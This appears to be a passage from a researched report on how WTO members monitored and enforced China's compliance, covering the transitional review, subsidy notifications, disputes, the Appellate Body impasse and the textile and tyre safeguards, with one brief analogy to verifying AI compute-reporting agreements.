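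In 2002, 11 members sent written questions and 23 asked questions or made statements at the meetings. In 2003, only 7 of the 146 members sent written questions, and only 11 took part at all. According to GAO, the seven were the United States, the European Communities, Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Canada and Mexico. Brazil, Korea, Norway and Pakistan spoke but sent no written questions. Some developing countries told GAO that the review was mainly a way for rich members to put pressure on China. Other governments preferred to deal with China directly.

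The WTO circulated China's papers for the Goods Council's review each November from 2004 to 2007 and in October 2009, usually a few days before the meeting. The members that made written submissions are named in the council's reports, such as its 2005 report.

| Meeting | Date on China's paper | Members that sent written questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2004 | 24 November | European Communities, Japan, United States |
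| 10 November 2005 | 8 November | European Communities, Japan, United States |
| 20 November 2006 | 16 November | European Communities, Japan, United States |
| 23 November 2007 | 19 November | Japan, United States |
| 30 October 2009 | 28 October | Japan, United States |

Participation was somewhat wider in other bodies. Canada and Mexico joined the usual three in the Subsidies Committee in 2005, and Taiwan joined them in the Services Council in 2007. The European Communities also spoke at the Goods Council in 2009, although it had not written to the council beforehand.

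By 2006 the meetings had become bad-tempered. According to the WTO's 2006 report on the Goods Council's review, the European representative objected to China's recent statement in the Market Access Committee that the review was discriminatory and that China would not cooperate. The US representative complained that some committees' reviews had been unproductive. China's representative asked where Section 18 required him to be productive, and said China would take part as the section required, "no more or less productive". Cuba took China's side and accused other members of double standards.

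The two sides then argued over the format of the report. China wanted it to cite the minutes by number without attaching them. The United States insisted on attaching them because China had refused from the start to provide written answers and the minutes were the main record of what it had said. The chairman suspended discussion of the item, consulted China and promised a factual report that took account of past practice. The council attached the minutes again.

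In 2007 the United States was still resubmitting questions that it said China had not answered in the committees. In 2009 China's paper for the Goods Council dealt with the repeal of laws that broke the national treatment rule by reporting no changes since the last submission. China's representative said that the concerns members raised that year were not new and that China had already answered them. Both claims were partly true, because members did repeat themselves and sometimes treated an answer they disliked as no answer. But some questions were new, such as a 2006 question from the United States about export duties that China had announced less than a month before the meeting.

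The Goods Council held its last review on 7 November 2011. It took note of the committees' reports and sent them on with its own, according to the WTO's *Report (2011) of the Council for Trade in Goods* (2011). The General Council finished the process on 30 November. *WTO General Council meets just before MC8* (Raja, 2011) describes statements from nine members. The EU, Japan, Australia and Mexico mixed praise with complaints, while Pakistan welcomed the end of the review. China thanked everyone and said that reform would continue.

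In his *Remarks By United States Ambassador To The World Trade Organization Michael Punke* (2011), Punke thanked Chinese officials for answering so many questions over the years. He also listed unresolved complaints, including export restraints and China's own technical standards, which the United States had raised in the 2006 review. By then, he said, the United States had taken China to WTO dispute settlement 12 times.

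### What the review did achieve

The review did make China disclose some information. At the first Goods Council review, China reported that 54 products were still subject to export controls, and that the number of companies allowed to export silk had risen from 43 to 99 in a year. In 2009, while defending its limits on raw materials, it gave that year's production caps for antimony (90,180 tons) and rare earths (82,320 tons). The review gave other members an official statement to hold China to, though they could have found some of this information elsewhere.

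US officials told GAO that the review made China more open about its trade policy, improved the exchange of information and coordination among Chinese ministries, and gave the United States a formal setting in which to raise problems with other members present. The point about coordination is the most persuasive, because China's ambassador to the WTO was among those who said the review helped the Ministry of Commerce get cooperation from other ministries. Many of China's promises depended on regulators outside the trade ministry, so a yearly meeting at which the ministry had to account for them may have been useful inside the government, even without a critical report.

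Some committees also did better than others. In 2006 the US representative praised the exchanges in the committees on anti-dumping, food safety and animal and plant health, and technical standards. Yet Annex 1A, which listed the information China had to supply, had no items for the Anti-Dumping Committee. The committee's members already exchanged detailed technical information at their ordinary meetings, and this habit may have helped more than a formal list.

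Still, the officials who praised the review had reasons to do so, since the US government had asked for it and put a lot of effort into it. They also told GAO that direct talks with China worked better.

### The ordinary Trade Policy Review

Every WTO member, including China, also goes through a Trade Policy Review, a periodic examination of its trade policies as a whole. China was subject to both reviews while the transitional review lasted.

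| | Transitional review | Trade Policy Review |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes through it | China alone | Every member |
| How often | Yearly for eight years, then once more | Every two to six years, depending on share of world trade |
| Subject | Compliance with WTO obligations, including particular laws | Trade policies in general and their effect on world trade |
| Who conducts it | Sixteen bodies, then the General Council | The General Council, sitting as the Trade Policy Review Body |
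| Main report | List of documents, plus minutes | A study by the WTO's permanent staff |
| China's answers to members | Oral | Written |
| Link to disputes | Members may use what they learn | Not intended as a basis for disputes or enforcement |

The WTO's staff, the Secretariat, write the main report "on its own responsibility", according to the fourth review of China, *Trade Policy Review* (2012). They ask the government to clarify its policies but don't need the government's agreement to publish, and the government gives its own account in a separate policy statement. The sixth review, *Trade Policy Review* (2016), is 164 pages long.

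The Trade Policy Review avoids both problems that weakened the transitional review. No member can veto the staff's report, and a government risks less by answering because the review isn't meant to be a basis for litigation. But a Trade Policy Review doesn't decide whether a member has kept its commitments. It can describe a tax refund in detail and leave readers to judge whether the refund breaks the rules.

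China's conduct in the WTO's regular committees suggests that fear of litigation was not its only motive. Members normally answer each other's questions there in writing, and officials told GAO that China generally cooperated, although other members could have used those answers in a dispute too. Chinese officials objected throughout that the transitional review applied to China alone. In 2006 the US representative granted that the review could be called discriminatory in that sense, but answered that members had also discriminated in China's favour by letting it join before its trade laws were in order.

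## How else did other members check China's compliance, and could they enforce it?

Members that learned little from the yearly review could still read the reports China had to file under ordinary WTO rules, collect their own evidence, and listen to companies that did business there. If they thought they had found a breach, they could bring a legal case, and China could not veto the result.

### China's reports on its own subsidies

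A notification is a member's own report to the WTO of its laws, subsidies or measures. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, members now report every two years on the subsidies they give to particular companies or industries. For each programme, a member states the purpose, legal basis, agency in charge, beneficiaries, amount and duration. A member that files late or leaves a programme out faces no penalty.

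China filed its first subsidy notification in April 2006, nearly five years behind schedule, and its second four years later, according to Gao's *WTO Reform and China* (2021). Neither covered local governments, although provinces and cities provide most Chinese subsidies, according to the US Trade Representative's (USTR) *2018 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* (2019). China took 15 years to report any local subsidies, and USTR complained that it had mostly listed subsidies it had already ended because the United States had challenged them.

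China's subsidy reporting has since improved. Xiang, Yin and Zi (2025), in *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies*, digitised China's notifications for 2001 to 2022 and counted 1,256 programmes, 996 of them local. The entries have also become more detailed. A WTO database shows that China's 2023 notification lists a subsidy fund for hydrogen fuel cells in the city of Changshu.

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the notifications were accurate and complete:

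- They looked for the Chinese documents behind the entries and confirmed at least 70% of them, which accounted for 99% of the reported money.
- They searched a Chinese legal database for new tax breaks from 2021 that China clearly had to report. It had reported all 12.
- They compared the notifications with 3,559 mentions of Chinese subsidies in US investigations. Leaving out vague mentions, about 80% matched. Export credits were the most common gap, and the unmatched items did not cluster in sensitive industries.

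This is good evidence that the notifications have some value, but it has limits. The comparison with US cases pools two decades of notifications, so a subsidy that China reported years late can still count as reported. The US cases also include only the subsidies that investigators had found. The notifications leave out indirect support, such as cheap credit that never appears in a government budget, which is much of what other members complain about.

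Other members also report badly. On 30 October 2026, the chair of the WTO's subsidies committee expressed serious concern about persistently low compliance with the duty to notify, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The WTO's staff can do little about it, because they have no legal mandate to analyse what members send in. They digitised the notifications for 2019–2020 and published them in 2023, but soon dropped the project after some members objected.

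### Counter-notifications

A member that suspects another of not reporting a measure can report it in a counter-notification. In October 2011 the United States filed one listing more than 200 subsidies that China had not reported.

The United States also filed a counter-notification on China's state trading enterprises, which are companies that a government gives special rights to import or export certain goods. China had reported on them in 2003 and then stopped. It reported again only in 2015, after the US filing had named 44 that China had left out. USTR said the new report still lacked much of the required detail.

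Both episodes suggest that a counter-notification can bring out information, but that only a government with a lot of resources can prepare one. The United States has brought five WTO cases over hundreds of prohibited Chinese subsidies, and USTR says it could do so only because of its own extensive investigations. Most members don't have the resources for that work. China also had no strong reason to respond, and USTR says China regularly answered US submissions to the subsidies committee without adding anything of substance.

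The United States, the EU, Japan, Canada and several others have proposed penalties for members that submit notifications late. Their draft would have the WTO publicly label such a member as one "with notification delay", restrict its right to speak at meetings and to nominate chairs, and fine it 5% of its annual contribution to the WTO. China answered that developing countries should only have to do their best, and that rich members should set an example and improve the quality of their counter-notifications.

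### The US yearly reports, and the companies behind them

When Congress agreed in 2000 to give China permanent normal trading terms, it also required USTR to report every year on whether China was keeping its WTO promises. USTR gets information from trade, customs and farm officials posted in China and from American companies. For the 2018 report, it invited written comments in August and held a public hearing in October.

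USTR's early reports were hopeful. According to Hillman's *China's Entry into the WTO* (2023), USTR credited China in the first report, in 2002, with reviewing more than 2,500 trade-related laws and regulations, repealing 830 and amending 325. The 2004 report quoted two trade associations that considered China substantially in compliance. By 2016 USTR called the overall picture "complex", and the next report, the first under President Trump, concluded that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry on the terms it did. The Biden administration's 2024 report still described China as the biggest challenge to the trading system (USTR, 2025).

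The change in tone partly reflects the state's growing role in China's economy from the mid-2000s, and partly American politics, since the verdict moved from "complex" to "erred" within a year. The reports are best read as one side's case against China. They contain a lot of checkable detail, and because no other government had to approve them, they could include conclusions that the transitional review never reached. But China had no part in writing them, and other members had no reason to treat them as neutral. Since 2023 China has published its own yearly report on US compliance, according to Xinhua's *China issues 2025 report on US WTO compliance* (2025).

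Companies see things that governments can't, such as what an official says in a licensing meeting, but they are reluctant to talk. USTR cites a study by a US industry association in which foreign companies described, in confidence, threats of retaliation from Chinese officials, usually spoken rather than written. Trade associations can complain on behalf of members that don't want to be named. The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) reports that industry groups brought new complaints in October 2026, as a senior US official accused China of seeking dominance over whole industrial sectors. Company reports can understate or overstate violations, because the companies with the most to lose stay quiet and those that do speak often want protection from Chinese competitors.

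### How a WTO dispute works

Governments bring WTO cases; companies can't. A case goes through these steps:

1. The complaining member asks the other for consultations. If they haven't settled the matter within 60 days, it can ask for a panel.
2. The Dispute Settlement Body, where all members sit, considers the request. The accused member can block it once. At the next meeting the body sets up the panel unless every member present agrees not to.
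3. The panel, normally three independent experts, hears both sides and writes a report.
4. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts the report within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it.
5. An appeal, on points of law only, goes to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three of its members hear each case, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopts their ruling on the same terms.
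6. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If it doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Again, only a unanimous objection can stop this.

In a current example of the second step, Brazil asked for a panel on new US tariffs on 24 November 2026 and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States can't block the panel on its own.

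Trade lawyers call the rule in steps 2, 4 and 6 reverse consensus. A report is adopted unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so adoption is automatic in practice. Governments deliberately replaced the GATT rule, which let a losing government block the ruling against it, much as China could block any criticism in the transitional review.

| Decision | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
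| Criticise China in the transitional review | Any one member, including China |
| Set up a dispute panel | All members together (one member can delay it by a meeting) |
| Adopt a panel or Appellate Body report | All members together |
| Authorise retaliation | All members together |
| Appoint members of the Appellate Body | Any one member |

### What the WTO lost in December 2019

The last row of the table turned out to matter most. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for several years, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case.

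Panels still hear cases, but a losing member can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them. The appeal stops the Dispute Settlement Body from adopting the panel's report, and the winner can't get permission to retaliate until the report is adopted. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. The United States did it in October 2020, after a panel ruled against the tariffs it had imposed on Chinese goods in 2018. China did it in 2021, after a panel upheld US safeguard duties on solar products. So a member can once again block a ruling against itself, which reverse consensus was meant to prevent.

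At the meeting in November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created obligations that members never agreed to, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

Some members, including China and the EU, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover its disputes with China, which are the largest group. Other governments negotiate instead. For example, China and Türkiye have asked the WTO to delay adopting a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while they talk.

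### The record of cases against China

By 1 October 2021, other members had filed 47 complaints against China. Several members often complained about the same measure, so these amounted to 34 separate matters. Of those, 15 ended in a settlement and 12 in a ruling that China then acted on. Six were still in progress and one had lapsed.

Hillman counts 23 US cases against China, about as many as all other members combined. The United States settled eight and won every one that went to a final ruling. Most members waited a few years after China joined before bringing cases, and many were reluctant to sue even later because they feared retaliation or couldn't get evidence.

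Seven of the 27 finished matters concerned China's own anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties. In the other 20, China almost always withdrew or rewrote the measure. It ended tax rebates for chipmakers, export subsidies for "famous brands", subsidies for wind turbines that used local parts, and export duties on raw materials. The clearest failure followed a case China lost on its controls over imported books, music and films. China opened up books and music but kept restrictions on importing films, and gave the United States more access for its films as compensation.

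How good this record looks depends on what counts as compliance. China amended its rules after losing the card-payments case, which formally settled the matter. But USTR still listed it as unresolved non-compliance in early 2019, and the first foreign network did not get a licence until over a year later.

China also had its own reasons to comply in many of these cases. Ending the chip rebates and the wind subsidies did little harm to its industries, and the export duties no longer fitted its plans for the sector. As with the tariff cuts, we can't tell from the record how often a ruling made China do something it strongly opposed.

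China compares well with other members, though. In November 2026 the United States was still filing status reports on a 2001 ruling about Japanese steel.

### What a ruling leaves untouched

The cases against China show three ways a member can gain a lot by breaking the rules, even if it then obeys every ruling.

WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a country that loses a case has to end its breach but owes nothing for the time it lasted. Apart from those over anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, every case against China that went to a ruling took at least three years from the first consultations to compliance. China kept its extra charges on imported car parts for about three and a half years after the complaint, and by the time it dropped them, its car industry was the second largest in the world.

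Duties on dumped or subsidised imports can last even longer, because China responds to a ruling by reopening its investigation and keeps the duty in place meanwhile. Its duties on American chicken began in 2010 and ended in February 2018.

A country can also repeat a breach, because a ruling covers only the measure in dispute. China set new export quotas and duties on raw materials each year. In 2016, about a year after China had complied with a ruling on rare earths, the United States and the EU had to bring new cases over similar limits on other materials. China removed those limits quickly, but it had gained time by keeping them until then.

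Lastly, a government can comply with a ruling and then pursue the same aim by other means. After the car parts case, China turned to heavy subsidies for electric and other new energy vehicles. The car parts ruling did not cover those subsidies, so any member that objected had to bring a new case.

Other members have done the same, and China learned to use the system as its main accusers did. The United States kept using zeroing, a method that inflates dumping margins, despite a series of rulings against it, and the US and EU fought for years over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus.

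### Were the terms at fault, or their use?

USTR's 2018 report says the terms of China's entry "have proven to be ineffective" in making China adopt an open, market-oriented approach. It also argues that no number of WTO cases could fix this, because China would always find another way to distort the market.

Hillman, a former member of the Appellate Body, puts more of the blame on how members used the terms. They seldom invoked the special protections that the protocol gave them, and they brought narrow cases about single measures or sectors. She had proposed that a coalition of countries bring one large case covering issues such as forced technology transfer, investment limits and opaque laws. The coalition would also have claimed that China had defeated members' reasonable expectation that it would become a market economy. She adds that American politicians had expected accession to help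 with human rights and nuclear proliferation, which the protocol never mentioned.

No member brought the large case, so it's unknown whether it would have worked. The claim about expectations would have been the hardest to win, because the panel would have had to decide how much of a market economy China had implicitly promised to become.

Mavroidis and Sapir (2019), in *China and the World Trade Organisation*, trace the problem to the WTO agreements themselves. The countries that drafted them shared a "liberal understanding" that governments would enforce contracts and property rights, and would not use state companies to undo their trade promises. They never wrote this down, which hardly mattered while the members that didn't share it were small. The subsidies agreement does not mention state-owned enterprises. It covers money from a government or "public body", and WTO judges have held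 that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. A cheap loan or cheap steel from a state company may therefore fall outside the rules unless the complainant can prove more than state ownership.

In Caixin Global's *Why China Hasn't Broken WTO Rules*, the Chinese economist Yu Yongding argues that the best test of a member is whether it obeys the rulings it loses, which he says China had done and the United States often had not. He also says Washington was unhappy with what China had promised and was trying to change the rules midway. China's commerce ministry similarly defended the country's subsidies in June 2026, saying that they strictly comply with WTO rules and that China meets its transparency duties, according to Xinhua's *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (2026).

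Yu's test is too generous because it counts only breaches that another member found, could prove and was willing to litigate, so it would miss nearly all the late notifications. But USTR has come close to conceding his main point. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, one of USTR's later reports attributes the "vast majority" of the harm to China's state-led system and not to its "periodic non-compliance". In January 2026, after a panel ruled for China in a dispute over US energy tax credits, USTR (2026) again called the existing rules inadequate to deal with excess industrial capacity.

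Mavroidis and Sapir's account probably explains the most, because it fits both China's good record in disputes and the continuing anger of its trading partners. But Hillman is right that members left some useful promises untested. China agreed that its state companies would buy and sell "based solely on commercial considerations", but Mavroidis and Sapir found no case on that promise almost 18 years after China joined.

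### Checking a rule and checking a system

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of checking as one. A member can check a stated rule by comparing a measure with a text, such as China's tariff on cars with the ceiling in its schedule. Checking a system means judging how a whole economy works, and the treaty may not describe what a good result would look like. The contents list of USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) has one heading for compliance with WTO rules and another for the adoption of market-oriented principles.

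A written commitment helps only if others can observe whether it is kept. China promised that its state companies would buy based on commercial considerations, but to prove a breach, another member would have to show what a company would have bought without government influence. In 2020 China reportedly restricted imports of Australian coal through informal instructions to state-owned importers, without issuing a formal measure that Australia could challenge. The protocol also forbids China from making approval of imports or investment conditional on technology transfer, and a Chinese law in force since 2020 bans officials from forcing such transfers, but these rules don't give outsiders a way to know what officials say to companies in private.

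Stated rules also have to be kept up to date. Customs services around the world revise their product codes every few years, and tariff ceilings then have to be converted to the new codes. USTR reported that, as of early 2019, China had still not certified its schedule in the 2002 codes, so members lacked an accurate current list of all its ceilings.

The same distinction should apply to AI agreements, though this is an inference from trade. A duty to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP is a stated rule. Inspectors could check compliance if they could see the computing and the parties kept the method of counting it up to date. An expectation that a state will not race for military advantage is closer to the hope that China would become a market economy, since a state could meet every reporting duty and still race.

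## Did the special safeguard against Chinese imports work?

WTO cases deal with broken rules, but Chinese exports could force a foreign factory to close even if China broke none. The accession protocol therefore gave other members the special safeguard, a right to limit surging imports from China alone. Governments rarely used it before it expired in December 2013. The United States, which had negotiated the clause with China, used it once, on tyres, and the tariffs saved few jobs, if any.

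### How a member invoked Section 16

To use Section 16, a member first had to establish "market disruption". That meant showing that imports of a Chinese product were increasing rapidly, in absolute or relative terms, and were a significant cause of material injury (or a threat of it) to domestic producers of similar goods. The procedure then ran as follows:

1. The member asked China for consultations and notified the WTO's Committee on Safeguards.
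2. If China agreed that its exports were the cause and that action was necessary, China itself had to act, for instance by holding back shipments.
3. If the two sides had not agreed within 60 days, the member could raise tariffs or limit the imports in some other way, but only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy the disruption. It had to give public notice first and hear importers, exporters and other interested parties.
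4. If delay would cause damage that was difficult to repair, the member could impose provisional limits for up to 200 days and consult in the meantime.
5. China could retaliate by withdrawing concessions of equal value, but only if the limits stayed in place for more than two years, or more than three if imports had risen in absolute terms.

Section 16 also dealt with diverted trade. If the United States restricted Chinese tyres and China sent the unsold ones to Brazil, Brazil could ask China or the United States for consultations. If those failed within 60 days, Brazil could limit Chinese tyres too, without showing injury to its own tyre makers. One country's safeguard could in principle have led a series of other countries to impose their own.

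Research on the years before China's accession gave little reason to expect restricted goods to surge into other markets. Bown and Crowley (2010), in *China's export growth and the China safeguard*, examined US and EU restrictions on Chinese products between 1992 and 2001 and found no systematic evidence of such surges. If anything, China's exports of those products to third countries grew more slowly.

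### An easier test than the ordinary safeguard

WTO members already had an ordinary safeguard under Article XIX of GATT and the Agreement on Safeguards. The comparison below draws on *Chinese Tire Imports*, a US Congressional Research Service briefing.

| | Special safeguard | Ordinary safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goods it limits | China's alone | Every exporter's |
| Injury to domestic producers | Material | Serious, meaning a "significant overall impairment" |
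| Unforeseen developments | No such test | The surge must result from them |
| Length of a measure | No fixed limit | Four years, or eight with an extension |
| Deals in which the exporter restrains its own sales | Allowed | Banned |
| When the exporter may retaliate | After two years, or three if imports rose in absolute terms | Soon after the measure starts, or after three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules |

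"Material injury" is the test in anti-dumping cases, which involve allegedly unfair prices. The WTO's Appellate Body has explained that ordinary safeguards need a much higher test because the exporter may have done nothing unfair. Section 16 applied the lower "material injury" test to Chinese exporters even if they had done nothing unfair.

The ordinary safeguard was also hard to defend in WTO disputes. By the time of the tyre case, other members had successfully challenged four US safeguards. The EU still followed the ordinary rules when it limited imports of preserved citrus fruit in 2004, according to *The WTO Contingent Trade Instruments Against China* (2009), a law journal article.

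### The textile safeguard

A separate clause in the working party's report covered textiles and clothing until the end of 2008. Rich countries had long limited these imports with quotas. WTO members had agreed to abolish the quotas by 1 January 2005, and producers in rich countries expected a surge in Chinese imports afterwards.

Under this clause, the limit took effect with the request for consultations, so China did not get 60 days to negotiate first. The Committee for the Implementation of Textile Agreements (2005), the group of US officials who handled requests, set out the formula in a notice. China had to hold its shipments to no more than 7.5% above a base level, or 6% for wool products. The base was the amount that entered the United States in the first 12 of the 14 months before the month of the request. For a request made in May 2005, the base ran from March 2004 to February 2005,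 so exporters could not raise it by rushing goods out in March and April.

American producers used this clause readily. The committee imposed quotas on knit fabric, bras and dressing gowns in December 2003 and on socks in October 2004. By then it had granted four of the industry's five requests, according to FreightWaves' *GAO says textile safeguard procedures need clarity*.

Producers then filed requests for goods that were still under the old quotas, arguing that a surge was imminent. Importers sued, and in December 2004 a US court stopped the committee from considering these requests. An appeals court suspended that order in April 2005. By then the old quotas had ended and imports were rising fast, and more quotas followed within weeks.

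The two governments replaced these one-year quotas with a broader deal in November 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China* (2005) explains that the deal limited imports of 34 products through 2008 and raised the limits each year. The limit for cotton trousers, for example, rose from 19.7 million dozen in 2006 to 25.4 million dozen in 2008. The EU had reached a similar deal on ten categories that June. American importers disliked the US deal but conceded that it was more predictable than the safeguard.

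Exporters could evade a limit on one country's goods by shipping them through another country and relabeling them. In November 2005, US customs sent inspectors to 195 foreign factories that it considered high-risk. The inspectors found 70 factories closed, and another 24 refused them entry. They rated 50 as having high potential for illegal rerouting but found evidence of it at only three.

GAO reported that no US producer asked for the textile safeguard again after the deal, and both the safeguard and the deal expired on time at the end of 2008. The textile clause therefore achieved much of what its supporters wanted. It gave US producers about three more years of limits on Chinese imports, at the expense of American shoppers and of Chinese exporters who had been promised an open market.

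### Section 421 and the presidential refusals

Congress put the special safeguard into US law as Section 421 of the Trade Act. Companies, trade associations and unions could petition the International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent agency, which had 60 days to decide whether Chinese imports were disrupting the market. If it found that they were, it proposed a remedy. The US Trade Representative's office then negotiated with China, took evidence from the public and advised the president. The process took about 150 days.

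The president had to grant relief unless its harm to the US economy would clearly outweigh its benefits or, in extraordinary cases, it would seriously harm national security. GAO quotes a House committee that expected "a presumption in favor of providing relief". President George W. Bush nonetheless refused relief every time the ITC found disruption.

| Product | Who petitioned | ITC finding of disruption | President |
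|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestal actuators | 1 firm | Yes, 3–2 | Refused, January 2003 |
| Wire hangers | 3 firms | Yes, 5–0 | Refused, April 2003 |
| Brake drums and rotors | 3 firms | No, 4–0 | No decision needed |
| Waterworks fittings | 1 firm | Yes, 6–0 | Refused, March 2004 |
| Mattress innersprings | 4 firms | No, 6–0 | No decision needed |
| Steel pipe | 7 firms and a union | Yes | Refused |
| Tyres | 1 union | Yes, 4–2 | Granted, September 2009 |

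In the first three refusals, Bush mainly argued that relief would cost American buyers more than it earned producers, and that other countries would replace the missing Chinese goods. A quota on pedestal actuators, for instance, which raise and lower the seats of mobility scooters, would have raised costs for elderly and disabled people. Motion Systems, the petitioner in that case, sued the president and lost because the courts held that the law left the judgement to him.

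His second reason reveals a flaw in the clause. A safeguard that restricts only one country's goods is easier to justify to other countries, but it also lets their exporters take the customers. GAO found that from 1988 to 2005, presidents granted relief every time the ITC found injury under the ordinary US safeguard, which covers nearly all exporters. The number of cases was small, and GAO could not identify every reason presidents treated the two safeguards differently, but one plausible reason is that other exporters would replace Chinese goods.

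These refusals probably discouraged other industries from filing petitions. No one filed one between March 2004 and August 2005, and trade lawyers told GAO they were reluctant to bring cases they expected the president to reject. The petitions also covered very little trade. US imports of Chinese wire hangers were worth about $9 million in 2001 and waterworks fittings about $23 million in 2002, whereas all US imports from China exceeded $196 billion in 2004.

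### The tyre case

In April 2009 the United Steelworkers union petitioned for limits on US imports of Chinese tyres for cars and light trucks. Those imports had risen from 14.6 million in 2004 to 46 million in 2008, while US production had fallen from 218 million to 160 million. Four US plants had closed, and companies had announced three more closures. The tyre makers did not join the petition, and some opposed it. Seven of the ten companies making tyres in the United States also had affiliates or joint ventures in China.

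The commissioners agreed that imports had risen rapidly and that the industry was injured, but disagreed about whether the imports had caused the injury. The majority thought cheap Chinese tyres had forced American plants to close. The two dissenters thought the companies had chosen to leave the cheap end of the market. These explanations are difficult to tell apart because imports would rise in either case if people still wanted cheap tyres. Chinese imports grew by about 31 million tyres while US output fell by 58 million, so they can directly account for little more than half of the fall.

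The ITC proposed an extra tariff of 55% in the first year, 45% in the second and 35% in the third. President Obama chose 35%, 30% and 25%, starting on 26 September 2009.

China had already filed a WTO complaint, arguing among other things that US law set too low a standard of causation. The panel rejected all its claims in December 2010 and declined to choose between the ITC's majority and its dissenters. In September 2011 the Appellate Body upheld the panel's rulings on Section 16, holding that the imports had to make an important contribution to the injury but could be one of several causes. This was the first time the WTO had upheld a safeguard in a dispute, and the final ruling came two years into the three-year tariff.

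The tariffs reduced tyre imports from China, which fell from 45.6 million in 2009 to 29.7 million in 2011. But total US tyre imports rose from 125 million to 150 million, so other countries sold about 41 million more. Some of that increase came from the recovery after the recession. In 2010, the value of tyre imports from Taiwan more than doubled, and imports from South Korea, Thailand and Indonesia each grew by roughly 80%. VoxChina's *The Impact of the China Tire Safeguard* notes that a few multinationals dominate tyre production, and such companies can shift orders between plants in different countries. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade, Tires, and Jobs*, a Goodyear spokesman said the tariffs had made no material difference to its North American business because it had left the low end of the market years earlier.

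Hufbauer and Lowry (2012) estimated in *US Tire Tariffs* that the tariffs saved at most 1,200 jobs in tyre factories and cost American consumers about $1.1 billion in 2011 through higher prices. That is more than $900,000 per job that year, and most of the money went to tyre companies.

The estimates of cost and jobs saved are both rough. The 1,200 jobs are the whole rise in industry employment from September 2009 to September 2011, with nothing subtracted for the economic recovery. The trade journalist Davis explains that the cost is based mainly on the average price of imported tyres before and after September 2009, but rising rubber and oil prices account for part of the increase in price. The safeguard therefore probably cost less than $1.1 billion and saved fewer than 1,200 jobs.

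Chung, Lee and Osang (2015) used a better method in *Did China Tire Safeguard Save U.S. Workers?* They compared tyre making after the tariffs began with a combination of other industries that had tracked it before 2009. They found no effect on employment or wages, because imports from other countries fully replaced the Chinese tyres.

China could not retaliate under Section 16, because imports had risen in absolute terms and the tyre tariffs ended after exactly three years. Instead, it opened an anti-dumping case on American chicken within days of Obama's decision. Hufbauer and Lowry estimated that the chicken industry lost about $1 billion in sales. The duties from that case stayed in place for more than five years after the tyre tariffs ended.

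Chinese tyre imports rose again after the tariffs ended in 2012, and the union soon asked for new tariffs, according to Tire Technology International. This time it used the anti-dumping and anti-subsidy laws, under which the president has no say, and it won.

### The job losses that the safeguard did not prevent

The special safeguard was almost unused during the years when Chinese competition did most damage to American manufacturing. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson, compares 722 local labour markets across the United States, some of which happened to specialise in goods that China began to export in large amounts, such as furniture. To separate China's growing capacity from changes in American demand, the paper uses China's exports to other rich countries to predict Chinese exports to the United States.

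*The China Syndrome* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. The areas more exposed to those imports also had higher unemployment, lower participation in work and lower wages. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) later estimated that competition from China led to the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

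Later research has mostly accepted the losses in manufacturing and disputed the total:

- Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019), in *US Exports and Employment*, found that growth in American exports created enough jobs to offset much of the loss.
- Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *The China Shock Revisited*, used confidential census records and found that many exposed areas moved from manufacturing into services, often within the same companies. Areas with less educated workforces, including much of the Midwest and South, made this shift much less.
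- Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that the growth of Chinese competition had levelled off by about 2010 but that employment and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019.

These findings are compatible, because losses can ruin a town even when gains in other regions offset them in the national figures. They also suggest that a temporary restriction was poorly suited to the problem. A safeguard gives an industry time to adjust, but the places that suffered most had not adjusted after a decade.

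In March 2005, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended ending the president's power to refuse relief on economic grounds. Granting relief more often might not have prevented much of this harm, because the tyre evidence suggests that many of the jobs would have gone to other low-cost countries anyway. Tyres may be an unusually bad test, though, since American companies had largely left that part of the market. A safeguard might have done more where China had few rivals and American factories were still making the same product, but no president tried one in those conditions.

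A credible safeguard might also have discouraged companies from moving production to China, though this is speculation. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found that jobs fell most in industries where normal trading terms had removed the largest threat of a tariff increase. Before then, Congress had voted each year on China's tariff rates, which made moving production there risky. The safeguard could have preserved some of that risk, but after three refusals in 14 months, companies had little reason to worry about it.

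### What an exit should cost

Trade agreements usually include an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that such clauses help because governments can't predict how much pressure for protection they will face at home. In the paper's model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers each year as political shocks hit each of them.

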